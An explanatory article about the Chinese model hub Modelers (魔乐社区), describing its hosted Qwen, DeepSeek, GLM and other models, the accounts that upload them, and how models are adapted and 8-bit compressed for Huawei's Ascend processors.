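# Open-weight models and datasets hosted on Modelers (魔乐社区)

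## What Modelers is and what its operators say it hosts

Modelers (魔乐社区, modelers.cn) is a Chinese website where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. Huawei launched it with Tianyi Cloud (天翼云), the cloud-computing company of the telecoms operator China Telecom. Much of the software around the site exists to run models on Ascend, Huawei's family of AI processors. The site had opened by 27 September 2024, when 天翼云 (2024) described it as already in operation but gave no launch date.

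### Open weights, hubs and processors

An AI model consists of code, which defines a calculation, and weights (or parameters), the numbers set by training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though the licence may restrict what people do with them. A model hub is a website that stores, describes and distributes such models. The best known is the American site Hugging Face, and the largest in China is ModelScope (魔搭社区), which Alibaba started with the China Computer Federation.

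On a hub, each model or dataset has a repository, which is a folder of files with its version history. One of the files is the model card, which describes what the model is, how to run it and under what licence. According to Modelers' *Model Sharing*, the site automatically generates a card, named README.md, with every new repository and leaves the uploader to fill it in.

A model's weights are numbers that any processor supporting their format can use, but its code is harder to move from one make of chip to another. Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the calculation into operators such as matrix multiplication and normalisation. Each operator needs a small low-level program compiled for the specific chip. Most developers work on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), where these programs come with Nvidia's CUDA software or are written by researchers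 in CUDA or Triton, another language for writing them. Once compiled for an Nvidia GPU, the programs cannot run on an Ascend chip.

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Huawei's *CANN Community Edition* lists components including a language for writing operators (Ascend C), a compiler that turns them into executable files, and a library for passing data between processors. On top of CANN, Huawei offers an adapted PyTorch and its own framework, MindSpore. A model that uses only standard PyTorch operators may need little more than the adapted PyTorch. If a model's developers wrote special CUDA operators for speed, someone has to write Ascend equivalents or work around them.

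The software versions also have to match. Modelers' *Installation* covers version 1.0.0 of openMind Library, the site's toolkit for training and running models, which works only on Linux with Ascend chips, also called NPUs (neural processing units). This version needs PyTorch 2.1.0 with one particular release each of Huawei's PyTorch adapter and CANN, and the machine must have a suitable driver and firmware. Someone with a working Nvidia set-up therefore has to replace nearly everything the model runs on.

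### The operators' account of September 2024

Li Baolong (李宝龙), the Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) product specialist in charge of Modelers, presented the site at an open-source conference in Beijing. Li named three problems in Chinese AI development: a shortage of AI resources in Chinese, tools that were hard to start using, and the difficulty of turning a model into a product that earns money. According to Tianyi Cloud, the two companies meant to address these problems by gathering good Chinese-language resources, providing easy-to-use tools for every stage of development, and helping partners sell what they built.

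That list does not include dependence on Nvidia. The account mentions Ascend only once, as the hardware a video model was converted to run on. The software manuals, which document support only for Ascend, show the site's technical purpose much more clearly than the launch rhetoric does.

Li described four components: a model library, datasets, "experience spaces" (体验空间, here called trial spaces) where visitors can try an application online, and a development toolchain. Together they were meant to cover language, vision and audio. Li's account mixes what existed with what was planned, and the two need to be separated.

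Modelers already offered free hosting and free display pages for models. Contributors could present a model with text and pictures, with video, or by letting visitors run it. Li said the site already hosted mainstream open-source large models, but did not name them or say how many there were. Model developers were joining gradually, and more models were to follow.

For datasets, Modelers already had a partnership with OpenDataLab, a Chinese dataset platform. The 7,000 datasets that Li mentioned were still only planned, as were more industry data and one-click transfer to outside data platforms.

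Li described the application services mostly in the present tense, including hosting for finished applications, functions for building AI agents, and a way to download an application and reproduce it offline. The tools were the least settled of the four. Li said Modelers "will support" (将支持) various deep-learning toolkits. Courses, seminars and contests were also still to come.

The only model Li named was Open-Sora, an open-source project for generating video. The company said Modelers was the first to release a version of it for Ascend, but this is hard to check. openMind, the organisation behind the site's toolkit, also has an Open-Sora implementation for MindSpore on GitCode, a Chinese code and model host. It was last updated on 14 September 2024, thirteen days before Tianyi Cloud's statement. If this is the same conversion, Modelers must have released it before 14 September for the claim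 to be true.

Later statements from China Telecom's side added more about the site's uses than about its contents. On 29 November 2024, 天翼云 (2024) presented Modelers as the platform for the Xirang Cup (息壤杯), a university AI contest that China Telecom and Huawei had set up, and said it supplied entrants with models, data and tools. At an event held by the market-research firm IDC the same year, 天翼云 listed the same four components as in September, in almost the same words.

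By 2026, at least, 魔乐社区 was adding models as promised. After Alibaba's Qwen team released three more sizes of its Qwen3.5 model on 25 February, the site announced that it had put them online, with instructions for deploying them on Huawei's Ascend hardware.

### Trial spaces with Ascend processors

A trial space is a container on the operator's servers that works like a small rented computer. The user configures it on the website and opens it in a browser. The tutorial *大模型推理适配实战* (2026), on Tianyi Cloud's (天翼云) developer site, goes through one from start to finish.

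The author first selects NPU computing power and a ready-made software image. The image contains CANN, openMind, vLLM and vLLM's plug-in for Ascend. vLLM is a widely used inference engine, which is software that loads a model and answers requests. Once the server has built the container, the author enters an access token and gets JupyterLab, a programming environment that runs in the browser. The only large addition is LLaMA Factory, a program for fine-tuning and running language models.

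A status report in the terminal identifies the processor as an Ascend 910B2 with CANN 8.2.RC1. The output also shows some of the gap between Nvidia and Ascend software. Loading vLLM produces warnings that Triton is absent, that certain GPU functions will be unavailable, and that one of vLLM's own compiled modules has failed to load. The Ascend plug-in then takes over, and a test confirms that PyTorch can use the NPU. The author then runs Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model that accepts images as well as text.

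This is decent evidence that the spaces work on Ascend hardware, but the model is small, at roughly 3 billion parameters, and the set-up is fragile. The author tells readers never to update any package themselves, and to delete the space and build a new one if they have. The tutorial appeared on 15 May 2026, but the session it shows probably took place about eight months earlier, since the log lines are dated 16 September and the Python build is dated 10 September 2025.

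### Getting a model onto the site and off it

To contribute a model, a user first registers an account and creates an access token, a password for software, with write permission. The site displays the token only once. The user then creates a repository through a web form or with a line of code. Modelers describes three ways to add files to it.

The first is openMind Hub Client, a free Python package for uploading files to the site and downloading them from it. Its `upload_folder` function takes a local folder path, the repository name and the token, and uploads everything in the folder. The user must also specify the type for a dataset or a trial space, because the default is a model.

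The second way to upload files is with Git, the standard version-control program. The contributor makes a local copy of the empty repository, adds the model files and pushes the change back, using the token in place of a password. Files over 100 MB, in practice the weights, require the Git LFS extension.

A training script can also upload a model. If the `push_to_hub` setting in openMind Library's training module is on, the script sends the finished model and its configuration files to the repository when training ends. The repository is public unless the user chooses otherwise.

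These instructions include no step in which the site tests whether a model runs on Ascend. A model's presence on Modelers is therefore weak evidence that it does, and a reader has to look in the repository for an explicit statement or a deployment guide.

The tutorial on trial spaces shows how to download the Qwen weights from one Modelers account, confirm that they work, and upload them to a new repository of the same name under another account. Each reader who follows the example adds a repository to the site without adding a new model.

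Downloading is simpler. Public files need no token, but private ones do, according to openMind's description of the client. Modelers' *Downloading Files* documents two functions, `om_hub_download`, which fetches a single file, and `snapshot_download`, which fetches a whole model, dataset or trial space repository. Users can filter by file type, for example to read a model's configuration without downloading many gigabytes of weights. As a precaution, the client blocks writes to system folders. Git also works for downloads, but according to the tutorial, a plain clone may leave out the large files, which the user then has to fetch with a separate Git LFS command.

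With openMind Library installed, a user can also run a hosted model directly. One Modelers example uses about ten lines of code to load the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from the hub and produce a picture of an astronaut in a jungle. A companion package, `openmind-datasets`, serves the site's datasets, according to its entry on PyPI, the public index of Python software.

Many of the function names, including `snapshot_download` and `push_to_hub`, are the same as in Hugging Face's own libraries, so developers can probably adapt their existing Hugging Face scripts with few changes.

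### Connections to other hubs

The client can also connect to other hubs. Modelers' *Interconnection with Third-party Communities*, in the documentation for version 0.9, lists five hubs, including Modelers, with very different degrees of support.

| Hub | What the client can do there | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Modelers | Everything | None; this is the default |
| OpenI (Chinese AI community) | Create repositories; upload and download models and datasets | No branches; models and datasets sit inside "projects" |
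| GitCode | Upload, download and list files | Token required even for public downloads; at most 100 files listed per folder level |
| Gitee AI (model hub of the Chinese code host Gitee) | Download only | User must name the branch |
| Hugging Face | Upload, download, create repositories and branches | No description or licence when creating a repository |

Version 0.9 of the client could not fetch models from ModelScope, China's largest hub, so users had to download them with other software before bringing them to Modelers. This may have changed by version 1.3.0, the release that openMind offers on PyPI.

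Copying between connected hubs takes only a few lines of code. Modelers gives an example script that downloads T5, a small language model, from Modelers and uploads it to OpenI. The same method works from Hugging Face to Modelers, so it takes little effort to fill a catalogue with weights that their developers first published elsewhere.

Modelers is more closely tied to GitCode than the table shows. GitCode built its own command-line tool on the openMind Hub software and pointed it at its own servers, so the two sites share file-transfer code.

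## Which models are hosted and who uploads them

Guides and announcements link to 44 named repositories on Modelers for the main Chinese model families, covering 17 distinct models. These counts exclude the small demonstration models in the site's own manuals. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 30 of the repositories and DeepSeek for 12. The true numbers are probably higher, because guides concentrate on prominent releases. A link shows only that a repository existed when someone wrote the guide.

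| Model | Parameters (billions) | Original release | Evidence of a Modelers copy | Named repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 671 each | December 2024, January 2025 | V3 by May 2025; R1 undated | 6 |
| Distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5, 7, 8 | January 2025 | February 2025 or later | 6 |
| InternLM2.5 chat | 1.8 | 2024 | Undated tutorial | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 | 4 February 2026 | At release, according to Huawei | 3 |
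| GLM-5 | 744 | 12 February 2026 | By 26 February 2026 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5, largest size | 397 | 16 February 2026 | Late February 2026 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5, medium sizes | 122, 35, 27 | 25 February 2026 | At release, according to the site | 9 |
| Qwen3.5, small sizes | 9, 4, 2, 0.8 | 2 March 2026 | Within three days | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 2026 | Around release | 2 |

### Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen3.5 in eight sizes over two weeks. The largest, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves computation by sending each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Qwen3.5-27B has no second number in its name because it is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

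魔乐社区 linked to repositories for the four larger sizes in one announcement, and 魔乐社区 did the same for the four small ones in another. 天翼云's *基于SGLang在昇腾上部署Qwen3.5新模型* (2026), a guide of 12 May, adds four more. Together the links lead to 25 repositories under four accounts:

- Qwen-AI has the original weights of all eight models in BF16, a format that stores each parameter in 16 bits.
- vLLM_Ascend has eight repositories of instructions for running the models on Ascend with vLLM.
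- SGLangAscend has seven repositories of instructions for SGLang, another inference engine. It also has a W8A8 version of the 397B model, a compressed form that stores weights and activations (the intermediate results) as 8-bit numbers.
- Eco-Tech has a W8A8 version of the 397B model too.

Of the 25 repositories, 15 are guides and 10 hold weights. Three of those ten hold the same 397B model. The number of repositories is therefore about three times the number of models. Any site-wide total that counts repositories also overstates the number of models, and tutorials that teach users to re-upload a model add to the overcount.

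A repository's name doesn't reliably indicate its contents either. Both W8A8 repositories have names ending in "mtp", for multi-token prediction, which lets a model draft several tokens at once. But 魔乐社区 and 天翼云 both label the compressed model as lacking it.

The site keeps up with new releases. Its announcement of the small models advertises a livestream for "this Thursday", 5 March, so they were online within three days of release. The adaptation work may have started before Alibaba released the first Qwen3.5 model. One sample reply in the vLLM guides has a timestamp of 14 February, two days before that release, so someone was already running a Qwen3.5 model by then if the server's clock was right.

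Those sample replies are poor evidence that each model works, however. For the prompt "The future of AI is", the guides to Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B all show an identical paragraph, which four different models are very unlikely to have written. The guides to the last three also show the same reply to a question about an image, with the same identification number and timestamp, and only the model's name changes between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. The samples were evidently copied from one guide to the next. 魔乐社区 describes the adapted Qwen3.5 models as early trial versions whose performance still needs work.

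Qwen3.6 followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Qwen released a 35B mixture-of-experts model and, a week later, a dense 27B model, and 魔乐社区 announced that it hosted both sets of weights. It also offered W8A8 versions, guides for vLLM and SGLang, and versions for FlagOS, a software layer meant to run models on several makes of chip. If each model had one repository of each kind, there would be ten, but only `Qwen-AI/Qwen3.6-27B` and `vLLM_Ascend/Qwen3.6-27B` have confirmed names. According to the announcement, the 27B model scores 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 76.2 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

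Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80B model for programming agents, has three repositories, all linked by 华为计算 (2026), the publicity channel of Huawei's computing business. The weights are under the Qwen-AI account, a guide to running the model is under vLLM_Ascend, and a guide to training it is under MindSpeed, an account named after Huawei's training software. The training guide is unusual because most of the other repositories are only for running models.

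### DeepSeek and the Orange Pi collection

The original DeepSeek weights are under State_Cloud, an account named after China Telecom's cloud business. An article on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, links to five repositories under that account. Two hold the original models, `DeepSeek-V3` and `DeepSeek-R1-origin`, and the other three hold W8A8 versions, one of V3 and two of R1. The article lists the Hugging Face and Modelers addresses of the originals as alternative sources.

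A sixth repository, `MindSpore-Lab/DeepSeek-V3`, contains code for running V3 with Huawei's MindSpore framework, according to MindSpore. DeepSeek updated V3 on 24 March 2025, and MindSpore's community report for April 2025 says an adapted version was on Modelers. The adapted version therefore appeared within about five weeks of the update.

It is unconfirmed whether Modelers hosts newer DeepSeek models, including the W8A8 version for Ascend described in vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*.

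Modelers also hosts three small models for the OrangePi AIpro, a single-board computer with an Ascend processor and 24 GB of memory. DeepSeek made them by distillation, training small models on the outputs of its large model R1. Two started as Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the third as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the American company Meta.

According to another CSDN article, Modelers worked with Huawei's Ascend business and Orange Pi to put the models, tutorials and sample code in one area of the site. The software packages in the article are dated 11 February 2025, about three weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

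Each model has two repositories. One, from State_Cloud, contains the weights in FP16, a 16-bit format. The other, from an account named after Huawei's inference engine MindIE, contains code for the board. The 1.5B model comes with 8-bit weights, but users of the other two have to produce their own by following the model card. At 16 bits, the 8B model's weights take up about 16 GB, which leaves about 8 GB for everything else on a 24 GB board.

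### GLM and InternLM

GLM is a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, is the largest model with a confirmed repository on Modelers. On 26 February, two weeks after the model's release, the Huawei-started Linux project openEuler published a guide that links to `Eco-Tech/GLM-5-w4a8` (openEuler, 2026).

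This copy stores the weights as 4-bit numbers and the activations as 8-bit numbers so that the model fits on one Ascend server. The server in the guide has 16 processors with 64 GB of memory each, or about 1,000 GB in all. At 16 bits per parameter, GLM-5 would need almost 1,500 GB for its weights alone.

The team that adapts vLLM to Ascend splits its GLM versions between Modelers and ModelScope. vLLM's *GLM-5 与 GLM-5.1* directs readers to Modelers for three compressed versions of GLM-5.1, the successor to GLM-5. It directs them to ModelScope for GLM-5 itself and for a version of GLM-5.1 made for the newer Ascend 950DT chips.

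There is no confirmed copy of the original 16-bit GLM weights on Modelers. It is also unclear whether Modelers hosts the older GLM-4-0414 series, which Zhipu released in April 2025. MindSpore's April report announces the series and links to Modelers for the code to run it, but the link leads to the DeepSeek-V3 repository, presumably by mistake.

InternLM, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has only one confirmed repository on Modelers, `Intern/internlm2_5-1_8b-chat`. The InternLM project's training camp includes it in *玩转HF/魔搭/魔乐社区*, a lesson on using Hugging Face, ModelScope and Modelers. The lesson uses small InternLM models as examples on all three hubs.

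### Models from Huawei and China Telecom

Huawei's own open-weight model family is openPangu. Huawei released openPangu-2.0-Flash, which has 92 billion parameters, on 30 June 2026, according to *华为：openPangu-2.0-Flash模型正式开源上线* from the Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体. Huawei presents the family as a practical example of training and running models on Ascend.

That purpose would make Modelers an obvious place to publish Flash, but no copy of Flash or its companion, openPangu-2.0-Pro, is confirmed there. This is only weak evidence that they are absent, since guides mention only part of the catalogue. On Hugging Face, mrexodia has published *openPangu-2.0-Flash-GGUF*, a conversion of Flash for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers.

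China Telecom's TeleChat models have firmer links to the site. MindSpore (2026) reported on 6 January that the company's AI institute, TeleAI, had trained TeleChat3-105B-A4.7-Thinking on Ascend processors with MindSpore. The model has 105 billion parameters and uses 4.7 billion of them per token. One "expert" sub-network processes every token, along with four others selected from a pool of 192. TeleAI trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, starting with general text such as web pages and books, then raising the share of science and code, and ending mainly with synthetic data. It released a dense 36B model at the same time.

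MindSpore lists Modelers, Hugging Face and ModelScope as places to download TeleChat3, China Telecom's model. The model is not exclusive to Modelers, even though China Telecom's cloud company helps run the site.

The same article contains instructions for downloading a MindSpore version of T1-35B, an older TeleAI model, from Modelers. The files total about 67 GB, roughly what 35 billion parameters need at two bytes each, so the repository probably holds full 16-bit weights as well as code.

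### The accounts and their owners

| Account | What it uploads | Probable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AI | Original Qwen weights | Unknown |
| State_Cloud | Original and compressed DeepSeek weights | Tianyi Cloud |
| vLLM_Ascend, SGLangAscend | Guides to running models; one compressed Qwen model | Teams adapting the two engines to Ascend |
| MindIE | Models for Orange Pi boards | Huawei |
| MindSpeed | A training guide | Huawei |
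| MindSpore-Lab | Code for DeepSeek-V3 | MindSpore developers |
| Eco-Tech | Compressed Qwen and GLM models | Unknown |
| Intern | InternLM2.5 | Possibly the Shanghai AI Laboratory |

None of the links leads to an account called openMind-ecosystem, so it remains unconfirmed what openMind uploads under that name.

Any registered user can upload models, so an account's name does not prove who controls it. MindSpore's *Modelers Contribution Guidelines* uses a fine-tuned version of someone else's model, ChatGLM2, as its example. The State_Cloud repositories hold weights that DeepSeek released and that were first published on another hub. One of the site's operators uploaded the copies to Modelers.

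It is harder to tell who runs the Qwen-AI account. Alibaba is not known to have claimed it, and the announcements of its contents come from Modelers and Huawei. Huawei's text on Qwen3-Coder-Next also links to the weights on AtomGit, the Chinese host that grew out of GitCode. That copy is in a collection called `hf_mirrors`, a name that identifies its contents as copies from Hugging Face. The name Qwen-AI does not show whether the weights on Modelers are also copies.

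The commands that 魔乐社区 gives for starting the Qwen3.5 models load the weights from a folder called `modelscope/hub/models/vllm-ascend`, which suggests that the engineers downloaded their test copies from ModelScope. Qwen-AI looks more like a mirror run by people close to Modelers than an official Alibaba channel, but this is an inference.

The evidence that the developer controls the account is somewhat stronger for Intern, because the InternLM project sends students to that account in its own course. This shows at least that the project accepts the account as a source.

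Huawei's role is clearest in the inference-engine accounts. vLLM_Ascend also publishes on AtomGit, where its guide, *Qwen3.6-27B*, ends with a statement that Huawei accepts no liability for infringement disputes. SGLang Ascend's *Qwen3.6-27B* covers the same model on AtomGit, so both teams maintain accounts on Modelers and AtomGit.

The Eco-Tech account does not list its owner, who is unlikely to be an ordinary user. The account's Qwen3.5 repository also holds the ready-made software image for vLLM on Ascend, which 魔乐社区 calls the official image.

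### Licences and model cards

A copy of a model should keep the original's licence. The developer's card on Hugging Face lists GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification as long as the copyright notice and licence text stay with the files. The compressed GLM-5 on Modelers should therefore include both, but whether it does is unconfirmed.

AtomGit has both a copy of the developer's card for Qwen3.6 and the vLLM_Ascend guide, which names Modelers as one source of the weights. The comparison is imperfect because the card is for the 35B model and the guide is for the 27B, but it gives an idea of what changes when an adaptation team writes the page. Qwen's card identifies the files as the weights and configuration of the finished model, lists compatible software and explains what is new. The guide describes the model in a few lines, and the rest is installation and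 launch commands. It also states that the team had not tested the model across several servers, or with one of the two accuracy-testing tools it mentions.

The guide has no safety section. It reports no tests for harmful answers and does not discuss whether running the model on different hardware and software affects its behaviour. Someone who relies only on the guide would miss any safety information the developer has published.

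The guide's terms could also confuse business users. According to its closing statement, the models and datasets are examples for non-commercial purposes only, and users should follow each model's own licence. If the developer's licence permits commercial use, as GLM-5's does, a notice like this in someone else's guide would not normally remove that permission.

Licence labels on Modelers need similar care. In its trial-space tutorial, 天翼云 tells readers they may pick any licence, and picks Apache 2.0 itself. That advice is for a new trial space, where the user may well own the code. Someone uploading a copy of another developer's model can't freely choose the licence, and readers can check the terms on the developer's original card.

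## What is changed in a version adapted for Ascend

A model "adapted for Ascend" may have exactly the weights its developer published, or someone may have converted them to another number format or compressed them. The deployment guides show four kinds of change, and one adapted version often combines several.

| Change | Example on Modelers | Effect on the model's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions only | The vLLM_Ascend guide to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None |
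| Another number format | `State_Cloud/DeepSeek-V3-BF16` | Very small |
| Compressed weights | `State_Cloud/DeepSeek-R1-W8A8` | Rounding of most weights |
| Altered code or a ready-made software image | The vLLM image in Eco-Tech's Qwen3.5 repository | None in the weights, though results may differ slightly |

### Why DeepSeek-R1 needed new weights

The fullest example is Modelers' *DeepSeek在昇腾上的模型部署* (26 February 2025), a guide to running DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's Atlas 800I A2 servers. Each server has eight Ascend processors, each with 64 GB of memory.

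DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. It released V3 only in FP8, with a script for converting the weights to BF16, according to CSDN's *文章对DeepSeek官方英文部署文档进行了中文手动翻译*, a Chinese translation of DeepSeek's instructions.

Ascend devices could not load FP8 weights at the time. The compression guide on CSDN lists the resulting error, which reports "fp8" as an unknown type. The limitation also applied to the Ascend 910C, which has no native FP8 arithmetic, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). Loading the weights therefore required converting them to BF16, which doubled their size. In BF16, R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,342 GB, while one server has 8 × 64 = 512 GB of processor memory.

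| Format | Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Servers needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1,342 GB | 3 |
| FP8 (as published) | 1 | 671 GB | 2, but these servers cannot load it |
| W8A8 | 1 | 671 GB | 2 |

The W8A8 version is half the size of the BF16 copy, which makes it about the same size as DeepSeek's own release. It exists because these chips can multiply 8-bit integers quickly but cannot handle 8-bit floating-point numbers.

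A running model also needs working memory, mainly for the intermediate results it keeps for each conversation. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* specifies two A2 servers for the W8A8 version, or one newer A3 server, which has 16 chips of 64 GB each. Either option provides 1,024 GB, leaving about 350 GB after the weights. The server maker 神州鲲泰 specifies four eight-card servers for V3 with converted weights (presumably in BF16), one more than the weights alone would need.

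### How 8-bit compression works

W8A8 stores numbers as whole numbers from −127 to 127, with a scale that a group of numbers shares. In the simplest version, the scale s for a group of values x, and the stored number q for each value, are:

s = max|x| / 127

q = round(x / s)

Multiplying q by s gives an approximation of the original value. If a group contains 0.50, −1.27 and 0.031, the largest magnitude is 1.27, so s = 0.01 and the stored numbers are 50, −127 and 3. Multiplying these by s gives 0.50, −1.27 and 0.030, so the last value is too low by 0.001. The error is at most half the scale s, which is 0.005 in this example.

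A single large value makes the whole group less accurate. If the group also contained 12.7, the scale would rise to 0.1, so 0.031 would become zero and −1.27 would become −1.3. FP8 handles such a mixture better because its values lie closer together near zero, whereas whole numbers are evenly spaced.

This is a particular problem for activations, the intermediate results. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* reports that activations in DeepSeek's attention layers span a range 10 to 100 times wider than the weights. Similar methods for reducing this problem appear in that paper and in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes a system Huawei built with the company SiliconFlow.

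Both give each token its own activation scale and each output channel its own weight scale. (An output channel is the set of weights that produces one output number.) This keeps the arithmetic cheap. If token i has scale aᵢ and channel j has scale bⱼ, the output is

yᵢⱼ = aᵢ bⱼ Σₖ pᵢₖ qₖⱼ

where p and q are the stored whole numbers for the activations and weights. The chip can do the entire sum in whole numbers and apply the two scales once at the end.

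Both systems also shift some of the difficulty of compression from the activations to the weights. They divide certain activations by a factor c and multiply the matching weights by c, which shrinks the extreme activations without changing the product. The SiliconFlow system searches for the factor that brings the compressed output closest to the original. The search runs before the model goes into service, so it doesn't slow down replies.

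After rounding some weights, Huawei Cloud's method also adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. To do this well, it needs sample text that exercises every part of a mixture-of-experts model, so the engineers enlarge the sample until each expert has processed at least four examples. The SiliconFlow system keeps sensitive parts, such as some normalisation layers, in 16 or 32 bits.

### How much accuracy the compression costs

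*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* compares an 8-bit version of R1 running on Ascend with DeepSeek's official online service on 16 benchmarks. The 8-bit version scores lower on 11 and higher on five, and its average is about 0.1 points higher. Its largest loss is 0.73 points, on a Chinese test of factual questions, and its largest gain is 2.13 points, on the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval.

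Rounding is unlikely to improve a model, so the gains probably come from chance and differences in test conditions. Any loss on these tests is probably too small to distinguish from those effects. However, Huawei and SiliconFlow were testing their own system, and they left out benchmarks where they judged the test settings inconsistent. The 16 tests cover knowledge, instruction-following, code and mathematics, but not whether the compressed model still refuses harmful requests.

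The Chinese version of vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* also reports that a W8A8 copy scored 80.00 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 72.22 on GPQA, a science test. DeepSeek's own report gives 79.8 and 71.5. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points and the score is only a rough check. It is unconfirmed whether any of these results come from the files on Modelers.

### Getting R1 to run on several servers

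According to the Modelers guide, users can either download the finished W8A8 weights or download BF16 weights and compress them with msModelSlim, Huawei's compression tool. Compression requires running a single script, and the guide gives an expected run time of seven to eight hours.

The guide is mainly about R1, but its BF16 link leads to V3. The two models have the same structure and size, so a user could complete every step and end up with a compressed V3 by mistake. The V3 repository and `MindIE/DeepSeek-R1`, which the guide also links to, raise the number of named repositories for the main Chinese model families from 44 to 46.

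The compression guide on CSDN describes the preparation in more detail. The user has to:

- disable the lines in the model's code that call flash_attn, a library for fast attention calculations that Ascend does not support;
- install a sufficiently recent version of Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code;
- delete the entries about FP8 from the model's configuration file;
- set how much memory the script may use on each processor.

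The weights must already be in BF16, because deleting the FP8 entries does not convert them. The example settings allow 50 GiB on each of two Ascend processors and 1,500 GiB of ordinary memory, enough for the whole BF16 model.

Later versions of msModelSlim need far less memory. According to MindStudio's *Release Notes*, one test version can compress DeepSeek-V3.2 to W8A8 with a single 64 GB card and 100 GB of ordinary memory. The same version introduced layer-by-layer compression across several cards, which may explain the reduction. The next test version added W8A8 for the Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts models and W4A8, with 4-bit weights, for GLM-5. Eco-Tech's repositories on Modelers contain the same combinations, so it may well have used msModelSlim.

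Once the weights are ready, the user checks that the driver, CANN, the PyTorch adapter and MindIE have compatible versions. Modelers recommends using a ready-made image from Huawei to avoid most of this work. The image contains matching software and the scripts for running the model.

The user then sets up the servers to work as one machine. On each server, the user runs commands to check the cable, link status, network health and gateway of all eight processors. The processors must also have the same setting for TLS, a protocol that secures network connections. The guide recommends turning TLS off everywhere, which is sensible only on a network that outsiders cannot reach. Finally, the user writes a file listing the addresses of all the servers and processors. The communication software needs this file to send data between them.

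The user first tests the model by itself, then starts it as a service that accepts requests from other programs. 神州鲲泰's instructions for V3 include changing the ownership and permissions of the model folder, setting the memory options and waiting for the message "Daemon start success!".

Not every model needs this much work. MindIE's list of supported models includes W8A8 versions of the 14B and 32B Qwen3 models but none for those with up to 8 billion parameters, most of which can run on a single card. Its download links go to Hugging Face and ModelScope, with no column for Modelers, so users of Huawei's own engine do not depend on Modelers for weights.

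### Qwen3.5 on the day of release

The Ascend adaptation of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B changed only the software. The guide that 魔乐社区 published in February 2026 uses Alibaba's original BF16 weights and gives two ways to install vLLM.

The easier way is to download an image from Eco-Tech's repository and load it into Docker, a program that runs packaged software in isolated containers. The container uses the server's Ascend driver, so the user still has to install a suitable one there.

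The other way is to build the software from source code. The user needs CANN 8.5.0 and one exact snapshot each of vLLM, its Ascend plug-in and Transformers. The support was so new that the user also had to add a pull request (a proposed code change not yet in the snapshot) for both vLLM and the plug-in.

Same-day support therefore required a specific combination of unfinished code. Someone who installed the latest official releases that day would probably have lacked something the model needed.

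The launch command also uses conservative settings. It spreads the model over four processors and limits the prompt and reply to 5,000 tokens combined. It turns off graph mode, which speeds up a model by recording a sequence of operations and replaying it. These settings suggest that the engineers' priority was to get the model running at all.

Readers who downloaded the weights from Modelers may also have to change the ModelScope folder path in the launch command. That command starts the service on port 8010, but both test requests go to port 8000, so they would fail as printed.

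Exact version requirements can remain a problem after a model's launch. SGLang's page of recommended settings for R1, a model from January 2025, applies to one software image with CANN 9.0.0. SGLang tells readers to use exactly that version because later ones may break the set-up.

### DeepSeek's own code for Ascend

In 2025, engineers outside DeepSeek did much of the work of getting its models to run well on Ascend. DeepSeek began publishing its own code for the chips in autumn 2026. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released a set of basic components on 30 September, each matching one it had already published for Nvidia. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, DeepEP moves data between chips, and FlashMLA handles attention, the part of the calculation for which users had to disable a library in 2025. DeepSeek said these components came close to the hardware's limits in several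 key tests, and credited Huawei's engineers with helping to optimise them.

On 20 October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the inference engine behind its own services, with support for both Nvidia and Ascend. DeepInfer initially supported only one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to the public on Ascend 950 chips.

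It also published performance figures from this service. 中华网's *华为昇腾概念股14股涨停 开源代码推动市场反应* (2026) compares them with DeepSeek's figures for a competing chip that the company did not name. The industry generally assumes it is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms |
| Output speed per request | 138 tokens/s | 239 tokens/s |
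| Estimated revenue per card per hour | ¥118 | ¥318 |

In a statement reprinted in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), DeepSeek ranks Ascend's speed and economy in the top tier worldwide. Its own comparison only partly supports this. The wait for the first token is about a third longer on Ascend than on the rival chip, which few users would notice, but the rival generates text 1.7 times as fast and brings in 2.7 times as much revenue per card. The revenue figure excludes costs, so Ascend could still be the better buy if its cards are cheap enough to purchase and run.

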